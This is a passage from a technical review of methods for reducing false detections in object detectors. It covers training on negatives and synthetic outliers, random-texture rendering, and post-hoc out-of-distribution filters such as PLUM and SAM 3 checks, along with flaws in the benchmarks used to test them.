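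Another solution is to mix the unfamiliar images with ordinary ones before computing average precision (AP). *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added 3,772 ImageNet photographs without any COCO objects to the 5,000 COCO validation images. The number of real objects stays the same, so AP falls only if false boxes on the added photographs rank above correct ones. Multiplying all the scores by 0.6 would not change AP, because the ranking would stay the same.

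At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the AP of a YOLOv9 model fell from 72.8 to 65.7 on the mixed set. RT-DETR lost 7.8 points, but Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage detector, lost only 2.9. The photographs are a hard selection, because Liu and colleagues kept only those on which another detector had produced at least one detection. They tested existing detectors without retraining any. A simple way to settle the question would be to use such a mixed set to test the YOLOv10 models from before and after training.

 

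Both effects probably contribute. The pedestrian detector shows that a model can learn a real distinction from negative examples, while YOLOv10's lower average confidence suggests that it also became less likely to report detections in general. How much each effect contributes is unknown.

### What it costs

In the main experiment on driving data, YOLOv10's mAP fell from 26.3 to 25.6, and it fell further in some variations. Training with only the 2,000 error-prone driving images and near negatives from another dataset, Objects365, reduced false boxes to 118 near and 55 far, but lowered mAP to 24.3, about 8% below the original score.

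The background rule for Faster R-CNN shows that mAP alone can understate the loss of correct detections. On driving data, the rule lowered mAP only from 26.4 to 25.2, but it lowered recall from 0.72 to 0.64. Many of the boxes it discards are around small objects, which can include distant pedestrians.

Whether fewer false detections are worth more missed objects depends on the use. If a wildlife camera sends hundreds of false alerts a day, missing a few more animals may be worth it to reduce them. For automatic braking, missing a pedestrian is usually much worse than detecting one who isn't there, so developers would need to check recall for pedestrians specifically.

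### The errors that remain

Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake that their VOC detector still made after both the extra training and the filter.

Some false detections involve close lookalikes. The detector reported a white tiger cub as a cat and a narrow bench as a chair. These errors depend partly on how the dataset defines its classes, since a tiger belongs to the cat family and a narrow bench is used much like a chair. Training on more negative examples could teach the detector to reject tiger cubs, but it may also make it miss some pale or striped cats.

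Other mistakes seem to come from the surroundings. The detector reported a monkey on green grass as a bird, and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to the grass and the sea, and their saliency maps of false bird detections among leaves fit that explanation. But the platform is also structured somewhat like a ship, so the sea may not be the only cause. Placing the same monkey on a different background would test this explanation.

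In the third group, the object shares its outline with a listed class. The detector mistook a plant for a bird because of its bird-like posture, and a sculpture of a bear in clothes for a person. The bear's clothes are also a misleading cue, but these cases still show that overall shape can fool a detector, as local patterns can.

Wu and colleagues give examples of each kind of mistake but no counts, so the most common kind is unknown. The examples are also the mistakes that remained after two rounds of correction, and may differ from those a detector makes without correction.

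### When reporting nothing is the wrong answer

A car whose detector mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will probably brake. After training with horses as background, the detector may miss the horse entirely, and the car may drive on unless another part of the system detects the obstacle. This training reduces false pedestrian detections but may make the car more dangerous.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) takes the opposite approach because a filter can only flag an unfamiliar object if the detector has drawn a box around it. The method adds one class for unfamiliar objects and trains the detector to find them like any other class. A horse should then get a box labelled "unfamiliar" instead of a box labelled "pedestrian" or no box at all.

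The two approaches suit different uses. Treating unlisted objects as background makes sense for a litter counter, which doesn't need to detect ducks, but a vehicle needs to detect obstacles even if it can't classify them. The method for street scenes also doesn't require photographs of real unfamiliar objects, because it adds synthetic ones to the training images.

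## Does training on synthetic examples help?

Synthetic examples can serve as negatives or positives in training. A negative, such as a generated penguin standing in a street, teaches a detector to reject objects outside its class list, which should reduce false detections. A positive, such as a rendered machine part covered in a random pattern, keeps its usual class name and teaches the detector to ignore the part's surface. This mainly helps the detector find real objects that look unusual.

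### Outliers made of numbers

Virtual outlier synthesis (*VOS*; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) creates negatives as lists of features instead of images. Faster R-CNN computes such a list for each object just before its last layer, and VOS generates lists for objects that don't exist.

The first step describes what normal objects look like to the detector. During training, the software stores the features of 1,000 objects from each class. It calculates the mean for each class, μ_k, and one covariance matrix for all classes, Σ, which records how the features vary together. These define a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, for each class:

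features of class k ~ N(μ_k, Σ)

The second step draws 10,000 random samples from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. If each object had 1,000 features, this outlier would typically be only about 8% farther from the class mean than an average sample, after adjusting for the spread of the features. VOS therefore trains the detector on samples that are slightly too unusual to be a horse, for example, and these may or may not resemble a zebra.

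The third step passes the outlier through the detector's last layer and calculates its energy from the class outputs f_k:

E = −log(sum of exp(f_k) over all classes k)

Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while outputs of −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6, although softmax gives both the same confidence. (For detectors, VOS also learns a weight for each class in the sum.) A small extra network turns the energy into a probability that the object belongs to a listed class. Training adds an uncertainty loss that pushes this probability up for real training objects and down for the outliers:

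total loss = detection loss + β × uncertainty loss

In use, the detector draws its boxes as before, and the extra network flags some of them as unfamiliar. Du and colleagues measured this with FPR95, the share of detections on unfamiliar objects that are accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of detections on familiar objects. Lowering every score equally cannot improve FPR95, because the threshold would fall by the same amount.

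VOS lowered FPR95 from 56.9% with the energy score alone to 47.5% for a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC and tested on unfamiliar objects from COCO. For a detector trained on the driving scenes of BDD100k, FPR95 fell from 60.1% to 44.3%. Accuracy on the listed classes hardly changed, going from 48.7 to 48.9 mAP on VOC and from 31.2 to 31.3 on BDD100k. However, VOS still fails to flag almost half of the unfamiliar detections.

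Du and colleagues also compared other sources of outliers by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar detection scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The energy score without any outliers reached 83.7%, pure Gaussian noise in place of features reached 86.0%, and VOS reached 88.7%, so nearly half of VOS's gain over the energy score doesn't depend on sampling at the edge of a class. Real outliers from Open Images did slightly better than VOS, at 90.2%.

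More recent results cast doubt on whether the extra training is needed. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) reran VOS from its public model and compared it with a score that needs no retraining or outliers. Their score had the higher AUROC in all four tests, including 91.5% against 89.6% for VOS in the test with VOC and COCO. They also cite an analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO.

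### Replacing a dog with a fox

Image generators made it practical to train on pictures of unfamiliar objects instead of synthetic features. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) used one to produce photorealistic outliers for training image classifiers. Detectors also need the unfamiliar object to appear in an ordinary scene, with an accurate box around it.

In *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) automated this. They gave the language model GPT-4 the name of a listed class and asked for unlisted objects of similar size and use. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then painted one of these over a real object in a training photograph, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. A third model, SAM, outlined the new object so that the software could correct its bounding box.

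The software also compared the detector's features for the old and new objects, and kept only pairs with moderate similarity. Above a similarity of 0.9, the edit had often failed or produced a blur. At very low similarity, the generator had sometimes produced text or an unnatural object. Liu and colleagues then trained a small network to distinguish the features of real listed objects from those of generated ones. This network only classifies boxes that the detector has already drawn, so mAP doesn't change.

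The table gives FPR95 for Faster R-CNN. Lower is better.

| Method | Trained on VOC (COCO / Open Images) | Trained on BDD100k (COCO / Open Images) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 56.9 / 58.7 | 60.1 / 55.0 |
| VOS | 47.5 / 51.3 | 44.3 / 35.5 |
| Generated objects | 36.4 / 13.3 | 22.7 / 13.0 |

Generated objects did better than VOS in every column, but the result for VOC and COCO is less clear. The detector trained with generated objects rejected more unfamiliar objects at the chosen threshold but ranked boxes slightly worse over the whole range, with an AUROC of 86.5% compared with 88.7% for VOS.

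Liu and colleagues removed suggested objects that matched the test categories, so the network must have learned something that carries over to new kinds of object. It needed few examples, since cutting the number of generated objects from 14,000 to 2,000 raised FPR95 on COCO only from 36.7% to 37.8%.

The setting of the generated objects mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues used generated pictures of single objects instead of edited scenes, FPR95 on COCO rose from 36.4% to 52.0%. One likely reason is that the negatives could then be recognized from their surroundings alone. In a separate check, changing only part of the background around an object noticeably changed the detector's features for that object.

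### Teaching the detector to find them

Other methods train the detector itself on generated objects. *Dream-Box* (2025) also generates objects inside the boxes of real ones, aiming for anomalies that resemble the listed classes. According to *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Dream-Box uses these objects to train the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions, but doesn't add a class for unfamiliar objects because such a class might not generalise.

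Du and colleagues found some evidence for that worry. When they treated their virtual outliers as an extra class, FPR95 on COCO rose from 47.5% to 65.3% and mAP fell from 48.9 to 47.0. SynOE-OD, the street-scene method, also uses an extra class but got good results. Its outliers are images with bounding boxes, so they also train the detector to locate unfamiliar objects, which virtual outliers cannot do.

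SynOE-OD starts from a language model's list of 90 things that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items. Stable Diffusion paints them onto empty road or over listed objects. The training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 generated outliers, which make up about 16% of all labelled objects.

The test images contain real obstacles. The table gives the share of obstacles found and the number of false boxes:

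| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | mAP on listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed classes only | 26% / 144 | 61% / 6,772 | 29% / 3,932 | 42.2 |
| VOS | 3% / 17 | 40% / 2,359 | 17% / 921 | 42.0 |
| SynOE-OD | 85% / 471 | 57% / 1,222 | 65% / 2,565 | 40.6 |

For the first detector, any box on an obstacle counts as finding it, whatever the box's class name, so many of the boxes counted as false may be correct detections of ordinary cars and people. VOS did poorly, finding fewer obstacles than this plain detector on all three sets. But Du and colleagues designed VOS to assess boxes, not to find more objects, so the test suits SynOE-OD much better.

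SynOE-OD also produced many false alarms. About half of its boxes for unfamiliar objects were wrong on RoadObstacle, and about two thirds were wrong on LostAndFound. The scores don't show how often the detector draws a second box with a listed name, such as "car", around the same obstacle.

The gain is smaller for an open-vocabulary detector, which can already look for obstacles. Without extra training, Grounding DINO scored 48.3 AP on RoadObstacle, 19.5 on RoadAnomaly and 26.4 on LostAndFound. Training on generated outliers raised these scores to 54.3, 29.3 and 29.2. In one comparison, calling the new class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised the RoadAnomaly score from 21.4 to 26.9 but lowered the LostAndFound score by 1.7 points.

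Twenty of the 90 generated categories also occur in the test images, which could inflate the method's scores. Removing them lowered one SynOE-OD detector's scores by at most 1.5 points, while removing 20 other categories lowered them by at most 0.5. The Grounding DINO version lost about four points on LostAndFound in both cases. The detectors therefore don't depend much on having seen the same kinds of obstacle that appear in the test images, though some benefit from variety.

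SynOE-OD lowers mAP on the listed classes by up to about two points. Bicycles lost 3.5 points and trailers 3.2, while cars lost 1.2. Buses are also rare, but the software never painted over them, and they lost only 0.7. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from painting over real examples of classes that had few to begin with, which developers could avoid by painting only on empty road. Using fewer outliers also reduces the loss. A quarter of them lowered mAP on the listed classes by only 0.4 points and still raised AP on RoadObstacle from 12.0 to 46.4, close to the 48.7 with the full set.

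### Unfamiliar or just generated?

Image generators can leave traces, such as unusually smooth surfaces or a faint seam around the edited area. In the training images used by Liu and colleagues and by SynOE-OD, the listed objects are real and the unfamiliar ones are generated. A network could therefore tell them apart by the traces alone, without learning what a fox or a penguin looks like.

SynOE-OD found 85% of the real obstacles in RoadObstacle, whose photographs carry no traces of a generator, so it cannot have been relying on such traces alone. A detector could still rely on them in part, which would make it less reliable on real objects than on generated ones.

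Some indirect evidence comes from a fault in Stable Diffusion, which sometimes generated another car when prompted to replace a car with something else. The SynOE-OD software detects this by giving Grounding DINO both names, such as "penguin" and "car", and checking which one it assigns to the new object. It found 1,307 such cars and restored the original photographs in those places. Training on the restored images gave an AP for cars of 54.7, compared with 51.0 when the repainted cars were treated as unfamiliar objects.

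If the detector had learned only the generator's traces, those wrong labels should have done little harm to its detection of real cars. The drop in detection suggests that it also learned from the appearance of the repainted cars. But restoring the photographs also returned 1,307 correctly labelled cars to the training set, which could explain some of the improvement.

The restoration also has a drawback, because it removes generated objects that could have been labelled "car". Keeping them with that label would teach the detector that a generated object can belong to a listed class. SynOE-OD may get a little of this benefit from failed edits on empty road. If no object appears, the software deletes the box, so an edited patch that remains in the image counts as background.

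A direct test would use the generator to replace real cars in test photographs with other cars, then count how many the detector labels as unfamiliar. If it labeled the replacements unfamiliar much more often than the original cars, it would be reacting to the editing. Developers could also check whether the detector finds generated examples of an obstacle more often than real examples of the same obstacle in similar positions.

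### Random surfaces

Synthetic positives address the detector's reliance on texture. The general method is domain randomisation, in which developers render objects with random backgrounds, lighting, positions and camera angles. If everything except an object's shape keeps changing, shape becomes the most reliable cue. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (Hönig, Thalhammer and colleagues, 2024) credits Josh Tobin and colleagues with showing in 2017 that networks trained on rendered shapes in random colours can recognise real ones.

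Restyling training images with paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet, also makes texture useless for recognising objects. Hönig and colleagues instead wrapped random textures around 3D models before rendering them, so the pattern bends with the surface and adds information about the object's shape, and the lighting and shadows remain realistic. They used 1,226 opaque textures and rendered 50,000 images for each set of objects. The comparison images showed the same objects in random plain colours.

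The first comparison of restyled images and random textures used a classifier that had to name real industrial parts from TLESS, a dataset of 30 objects with almost no surface pattern. The classifier was right 63% of the time after training on plain colours, 76% after restyled images and 87% after random textures.

The results for detectors are much more mixed. Hönig and colleagues tested three of them on TLESS and on ITODD, a dataset of 28 metal parts, with two kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as blur, noise and altered colours). The table gives mAP with plain colours → random textures:

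| Detector | Augmentation | TLESS | ITODD (metal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Default | 20.2 → 70.1 | 21.1 → 23.5 |
| RetinaNet | Default | 23.1 → 69.5 | 15.0 → 13.9 |
| YOLOX | Default | 52.6 → 79.7 | 25.7 → 41.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Tuned | 80.5 → 77.9 | 46.2 → 46.6 |
| RetinaNet | Tuned | 78.4 → 74.1 | 41.5 → 44.2 |
| YOLOX | Tuned | 80.2 → 80.6 | 53.1 → 56.3 |

With default augmentation, random textures more than tripled the scores of the two older detectors on TLESS. On the metal parts, Faster R-CNN improved by only 11.4%, and RetinaNet got 7.3% worse. (Hönig and colleagues report a fall of 7.9% because they divide by the lower score.)

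Tuned augmentation without random textures also produced most of the large gain on TLESS, bringing all three detectors to about 80 mAP. Adding textures then made the two older detectors worse. Developers who already tune their augmentation therefore have little reason to expect random textures to improve results on plain plastic parts.

Metal parts benefited more consistently once the augmentation was tuned, with gains of 0.4, 2.7 and 3.2 points. Reflections constantly change how metal looks, so training images with varied surfaces may be closer to real camera images. Hönig and colleagues suggest that detectors with more learning capacity benefit most, because YOLOX improved in all four comparisons. The evidence for this is weak, since there were only three detectors and they differ in many other ways.

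The method doesn't need a large collection of textures. YOLOX reached 94% of its best TLESS score with 5 textures and 99.6% with 100.

None of these scores measures false detections on objects outside the list. Hönig and colleagues consider it an advantage that their detectors can recognise a part whose colour is unknown. However, a detector that does not rely on colour could also accept a wooden copy of the part.

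### When texture is the useful cue

Some object classes differ mainly in surface appearance. In *Combining Texture and Shape Cues for Object Recognition With Minimal Supervision*, Peng and Saenko (2016) trained one network on about 830,000 images rendered from 3D models of the VOC classes, and another on photographs from a web search. They considered the first mainly a shape network because the textures on the 3D models were unrealistic and varied little.

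When Peng and Saenko gave the networks real objects cut out of VOC photographs, the shape network recognised 78% of the cows but only 6% of the sheep and 3% of the horses. It usually called the sheep and horses cows. The network trained on web photographs recognised 52% of the cows, 63% of the sheep and 58% of the horses. The shape network did better than the web-trained network on objects with distinctive shapes, such as buses (82% against 44%) and bottles (60% against 12%).

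The networks showed the same weakness when used as detectors. A large share of the shape network's false detections came from confusing similar classes, especially for animals. But rendered images differ from photographs in more than texture, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

In a cleaner second experiment, Peng and Saenko rendered the same models in plain grey, which lowered the detector's mAP from 15.0 to 11.4. AP fell from 14 to 2 for sheep, from 13 to 6 for dogs and from 19 to 11 for horses, while cars and motorbikes each gained 3 points. Even crude textures had therefore helped with animals. Averaging the outputs of the textured shape network (15.0 mAP) and the web network (18.1) raised the score to 19.7. All these scores are well below the 44.7 reached by a detector with full training, partly because neither network trained on any labelled VOC images.

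Random textures differ from plain grey because a network can learn to expect grey. But both remove the link between an animal and its coat, so a detector trained on either would have difficulty telling apart animals of similar shape. For example, a zebra has a similar outline to a horse, and its stripes are the best evidence that it isn't one. A detector that has learned to ignore stripes would be better at recognizing a horse in a striped blanket, but would probably make more false detections by reporting zebras as horses.

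One way to limit this damage would be to randomise surfaces only for classes whose surfaces vary in real life, such as cars and mugs, and to add zebras with their stripes intact as negatives. Neither Hönig and colleagues nor Peng and Saenko tested this combination.

### Synthetic fakes and real ones

The most direct way to prepare a detector for fake objects would be to train it on synthetic fakes as negatives, then test it on real images of fakes. Liu and colleagues did something close to the training step. Their example for GPT-4 lists a mannequin, sculpture, scarecrow, doll and puppet as possible replacements for a person. But they tested on unlisted categories from COCO and Open Images and give no separate result for mannequins or statues, so their scores can't show whether the training helps with depictions of people.

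The closest experiment for transparent objects is by Sajjan and colleagues, who used rendered and real plastic objects. But they aimed to find transparent objects, whereas a detector of live horses would have to reject a glass horse. Hönig and colleagues used only opaque textures and tested on genuine parts with their usual surfaces.

These studies therefore leave open whether training on synthetic fakes, such as objects rendered in glass or with odd textures, can teach a detector to reject fakes in photographs. An experiment could render the same horse model with a natural coat, in glass and in bronze, and train a detector with only the natural version labelled as a horse. It could then test the detector on photographs of living horses, glass figurines and statues. The photographs should include horses with unusual coats, to check whether the detector has simply learned to reject anything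 that isn't plain brown.

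## Can false detections be filtered out after training instead?

A developer who can't retrain a detector, or doesn't want to risk its accuracy, can add a filter that checks each box the detector draws. The filter scores how unfamiliar the contents of the box look and rejects the box if the score is above a threshold. Developers set this threshold on familiar images, usually so that the filter keeps 95% of the boxes in those images. The system can then delete a rejected box or relabel it as "unfamiliar".

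### How filters score a box

Some filters use only the detector's class outputs. One marks a box as unfamiliar if its highest softmax confidence (the maximum softmax score) is low. Another uses the same energy score as VOS, −log(sum of exp(f_k)).

Other filters use the features that the detector computes for the box. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these features, z, are from the mean of the nearest class, μ_c, taking into account how features normally vary (the covariance matrix Σ):

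distance² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose the features of horses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A box 5 units from the mean is ordinary in the first direction but extremely unusual in the second.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest stored training examples, so it doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its mean. Box abstraction monitors (BAM) enclose groups of training features in boxes and treat anything outside them as unfamiliar. These boxes are in feature space, not in the image.

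Researchers usually compare filters by FPR95. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on familiar images and 200 on unfamiliar ones. They set the filter's threshold so that 950 familiar boxes pass. If 90 unfamiliar boxes also pass, FPR95 is 90/200, or 45%. A filter that assigned scores at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

Wu and colleagues tested these scores with PASCAL-VOC as the familiar dataset and Open Images as the unfamiliar one. The last column leaves out familiar objects that look unusual, a choice discussed below.

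| Score | FPR95 | FPR95 without unusual familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 72% | 68% |
| Energy | 93% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis | 85% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54% | 45% |
| BAM | 53% | 45% |

The energy score was barely better than chance, probably because YOLO gives each class a separate sigmoid score. When one class output is much higher than the rest, the energy is almost exactly the negative of that output. For example, outputs of 1, −5 and −6 give an energy of −1.003. The detector has already used the highest output to decide which boxes to keep, so filtering by energy is much like raising the confidence threshold a little. A filter that used only the highest output did about as badly, with an FPR95 of 92%.

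A score that fails on one detector may do better on another. Lee and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax, on the same pair of datasets and measured an FPR95 of 60% for the energy score but 98% for the Mahalanobis score. *SABRE* (2026) points out that researchers often assume a filter's benchmark performance will hold in practice. These results show that it may not hold even for a different detector on the same benchmark.

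### Errors in the test images

Most published results come from a benchmark introduced with VOS, which counts every box on a familiar image as familiar and every box on an unfamiliar image as unfamiliar. This makes testing simple, but it works only if no unfamiliar test image contains an object the detector was trained to find.

Wu and colleagues checked the benchmark's 1,852 Open Images photographs with a detector that recognises over 500 classes. They found 220 objects from listed classes, such as cars, in 104 of the photographs (5.6%). These objects made up 12.75% of the VOC model's detections and 13.77% of the BDD100k model's. Their share of detections was higher than 5.6% because detectors readily draw boxes around listed objects and often draw none in other photographs. Leaving out the affected photographs lowered FPR95 by 9.9 points for VOC and 5.6 points for BDD100k.

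Even a perfect filter would therefore appear to make mistakes. If 13% of the "unfamiliar" boxes contain listed objects and the filter correctly keeps 95% of those, its FPR95 is about 12%.

Most earlier filters are thus probably better than their published scores suggest, but no single correction works for all of them, because the errors distort the scores of good filters more than those of poor ones. With the same 13%, a filter that actually lets through 20% of unfamiliar boxes would score about 30%, while one that lets through 80% would score about 82%.

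Some published scores are suspiciously low. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) lists results for WFS, a method that simulates features of unfamiliar objects. Its FPR95 on Open Images is 11.3% for VOC and 7.8% for BDD100k. Liu and colleagues' filter, which was trained on generated objects, scored about 13% on both. If listed objects were as common among these methods' boxes, WFS must have rejected many of them on BDD100k. A filter could do this by recognising that a photograph comes from a different dataset, without judging the object. However, the 13% comes from Wu and colleagues' own detectors and may be lower for others.

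Conversely, Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the familiar test images from BDD100k and 8.7% of those from VOC contain unfamiliar objects, such as camels and penguins. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the filter rejects the box, the benchmark counts this correct rejection as a mistake.

This loosens the threshold. For example, the filter can reject 50 of every 1,000 boxes counted as familiar. If 30 of those 50 are really around camels and similar objects, it can reject only 20 of the 970 genuine ones. It then has to keep about 98% of genuine detections instead of 95%, which lets more unfamiliar objects through. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much this changes FPR95.

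Wu and colleagues also found that unusual-looking birds in VOC raise the threshold. Removing such unusual examples of familiar objects lowered FPR95 by 8 to 9 points for BAM and nearest neighbours, but hardly changed it for energy. This is a weaker criticism of the benchmark, because a detector should report a bird even if it looks unusual. They also identified the unusual objects by measuring distances between features, much as the nearest-neighbour filter does, so removing those objects was bound to improve that filter's score.

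### Comparing boxes of the same kind

A filter with a single threshold can reject some kinds of box far more often than others. Filters often score small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the picture as unfamiliar, even when they belong to a listed class. Lee and colleagues found that a distance-based filter with one threshold for all boxes rejected anywhere from almost none to 37% of familiar boxes on BDD100k, depending on their size and whether they touched the edge.

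Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical calculation in which half the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar objects are on average 2 farther out. A single threshold that keeps 95% of familiar boxes is about 11.3. It rejects 10% of the small familiar boxes but misses almost every unfamiliar object in a large box, because those distances are only around 2. FPR95 is 62% with this threshold and 36% with a separate threshold for each size.

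The PLUM filter therefore applies a statistical test to each box. The starting assumption is that the box contains a listed object, and the filter rejects this assumption only if the box looks strange compared with familiar boxes of the same kind. Boxes are divided into eight kinds, based on four sizes and whether the box touches the edge of the image.

PLUM averages the features inside the box, scales them to a fixed length and calculates their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It then corrects for the remaining effect of size within each kind, and ranks the box among n reference boxes from the training images:

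rank = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as strange) / (n + 1)

The filter rejects a box if PLUM gives it a rank below 0.05. In one example, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002 and a real horse a rank of 0.92.

The ranking limits how often the filter rejects familiar objects. With 99 reference boxes, a new familiar box is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the strangeness ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. This holds for every kind of box and any strangeness score, but only if the new box comes from the same distribution as the reference boxes.

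That condition is not fully met, because the detector was trained on the images that supply the reference boxes. On new familiar images, the actual rejection rates at the 5% level ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% for VOC and from 2.6% to 5.8% for BDD100k. Some kinds of box also have few reference boxes. BDD100k has only 68 for the largest boxes away from the edge, so the lowest possible rank is 1/69, or 1.4%, and the filter could never reject such a box at the 1% level.

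The table gives FPR95 for filters on Faster R-CNN. SAFE trains a small extra network on the detector's features, and VOS retrains the detector.

| Filter | Trained on VOC (COCO / Open Images) | Trained on BDD100k (COCO / Open Images) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 72 / 75 | 81 / 79 |
| Energy | 57 / 60 | 60 / 56 |
| Mahalanobis | 97 / 98 | 57 / 59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 60 / 61 | 43 / 39 |
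| VOS | 46 / 54 | 46 / 37 |
| SAFE | 51 / 24 | 24 / 14 |
| PLUM | 44 / 29 | 24 / 14 |

PLUM also uses a Mahalanobis distance, so its large advantage over the ordinary version must come from the features it uses and the ranking. The ordinary version uses features from near the end of the detector, where the layers have learned to handle only the listed classes and may have discarded what makes a zebra different from a horse. PLUM uses the last layer before that part. On VOC, changing the layer raised the average AUROC from 58.5% to 74.2%, and also ranking boxes by kind raised it to 93.0%. Ranking alone reached only 65.0%.

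Lee and colleagues also tested whether filters respond to the object or only to differences between datasets. They placed boxes on empty background in familiar and unfamiliar images. A filter that responds only to objects should separate these two groups of boxes no better than chance, an AUROC of 50%. PLUM stayed within 6 points of that in three of the four tests but reached 73.5% for VOC with Open Images, so its FPR95 of 29% on that pair is partly due to differences between the photographs.

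SAFE did much worse on this check, with results up to 44 points away from 50%. When Lee and colleagues took the familiar objects from COCO instead of VOC, so that both groups came from the same dataset, SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, while PLUM's changed by less than one. SAFE's low FPR95 on Open Images is therefore poor evidence that it recognises unfamiliar objects.

The benchmark can reward a filter for treating boxes unequally. For Deformable DETR, a faster-training version of DETR, about a third of the unfamiliar boxes in the BDD100k tests touched the edge of the image, compared with 2.7% of the familiar ones. A filter could therefore score better by treating every box at the edge as more likely to be unfamiliar. PLUM's ranking prevents this, and its average FPR95 in these tests was 28%, compared with 25% for the same distance with a single threshold. The higher error is acceptable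 if the filter would otherwise reject real cars just because they are partly out of view.

Lee and colleagues used the benchmark without removing the listed objects the audit had found in it, so the benchmark's errors affect their results too. PLUM also failed on some close lookalikes, including a zebra that resembled a horse.

### Asking a second model

Another approach is to check the detector's output against a larger model. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3 for this. If the detector reports a cow, the filter prompts SAM 3 with "cow" and keeps the box only if SAM 3 detects a cow in roughly the same place (an IoU of at least 0.2) with enough confidence. If the object is really an elephant, SAM 3 should detect no cow there.

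With Deformable DETR trained on VOC, this gave an FPR95 of 6.6% on COCO and 16.5% on Open Images. When trained on BDD100k, the detector gave 4.6% and 5.0%. These tests used only the first 200 to 400 images of each dataset. RONIN, the best earlier method that needed no training, repaints the object as the class the detector predicted and measures how much the picture changes. Its FPR95 was between 19% and 26%.

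SAM 3 has learned far more kinds of object than the detector. A zebra is unfamiliar to a VOC detector but probably not to SAM 3, so the results do not show how the filter would handle an object unfamiliar to both models. The filter may also be of little use against depictions, because if SAM 3 recognises a printed pedestrian as a person, the filter will keep the false detection.

The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is too slow for many car cameras. It is also less reliable for small objects. In the test with VOC and COCO, its FPR95 was 21.7% for small objects and 3.7% for large ones.

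Open-vocabulary detectors can do a similar check themselves if the developer gives them names for likely mistakes. *NegAS* takes a box's highest score among the listed classes and subtracts its highest score among these negative names. If a box scores 0.6 for "horse", a listed class, and 0.8 for "zebra", a negative name, the result is −0.2, and the filter will probably reject the box.

For YOLO-World with the VOC classes, this subtraction alone lowered the FPR95 from 21.3% to 13.5% on COCO and from 48.8% to 38.8% on Open Images. Zhang and colleagues also trained the prompts while leaving the detector unchanged, which lowered the figures to 9.9% and 23.3%. The 23.3% may be too favourable, because it was obtained with 20 negative names, whereas 10 names gave 40.6% and 30 gave 38.2%. Such a narrow optimum suggests that 20 suited these test images particularly well, and another set of unfamiliar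 objects might need a different number.

### Filtering compared with retraining

A filter needs familiar images to set its threshold and, for most feature-based scores, the detector's features for its training images, but it needs no photographs of unfamiliar objects. Retraining on near negatives needs the original training images, a few hundred to a few thousand negatives, and GPU time. However, a filter may need access to the detector's internals, which is not always easy to get. Montoya and colleagues could test only output-based scores on YOLOv8 because it has no final list of features tied directly to each box.

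Unlike retraining, a filter adds some delay. Wu and colleagues found that their nearest-neighbour filter took 0.30 milliseconds and used 4 megabytes of memory, which they consider minimal. Their reported speed of 3,376 predictions per second implies that the delay is per box. An image with 20 boxes would therefore take about 6 milliseconds if the filter checked them one at a time, a noticeable addition to the roughly 9 milliseconds that RT-DETR takes to process a whole image.

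In the same experiments, the filter alone removed 29% to 62% of false detections, and retraining removed more in 11 of 12 comparisons. Using both removed 67% to 93%. FPR95 alone would be misleading for this combination. For YOLOv10 on driving data, retraining raised the share of near false boxes that passed the filter from 52% to 60%, but the number that passed fell from 363 to 80 because the retrained detector drew far fewer boxes.

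The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods lose different numbers of genuine detections. A filter set at 95% rejects one in twenty boxes on familiar images by design. Some of those boxes are wrong, but others contain small, partly hidden or unusual objects that the detector classified correctly. Retraining lowered YOLOv10's mAP on driving data by less than one point, but this drop can't be converted directly into a share of lost boxes.

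The filter may also have rejected more than 5% of correct detections in these experiments. For the YOLOv10 model trained on VOC, it left 134 of the retrained detector's 326 near boxes, or 41%. That matches Wu and colleagues' FPR95 when unusual familiar objects are excluded. With those objects included, FPR95 was 57%, which would leave about 185 boxes. The stricter threshold, which gives the 41% figure, removes more false detections but probably also rejects many of the rare-looking birds.

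A filter is easier to adjust or switch off than a retrained detector. If the detector reports a horse as a pedestrian, a filter can also change the label to "unfamiliar", so that a car still brakes. A detector retrained to ignore horses may produce no box for the filter to relabel.

FPR95 does not count objects that the detector never boxed, and no filter can recover them. In the tests by Montoya and colleagues, detectors with filters correctly flagged only about 14% of unfamiliar objects that resembled listed classes. They flagged about 3% of the least similar objects with output-based filters and 9% with feature-based ones. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give a filter more boxes to check, but many of the extra boxes would contain only background.
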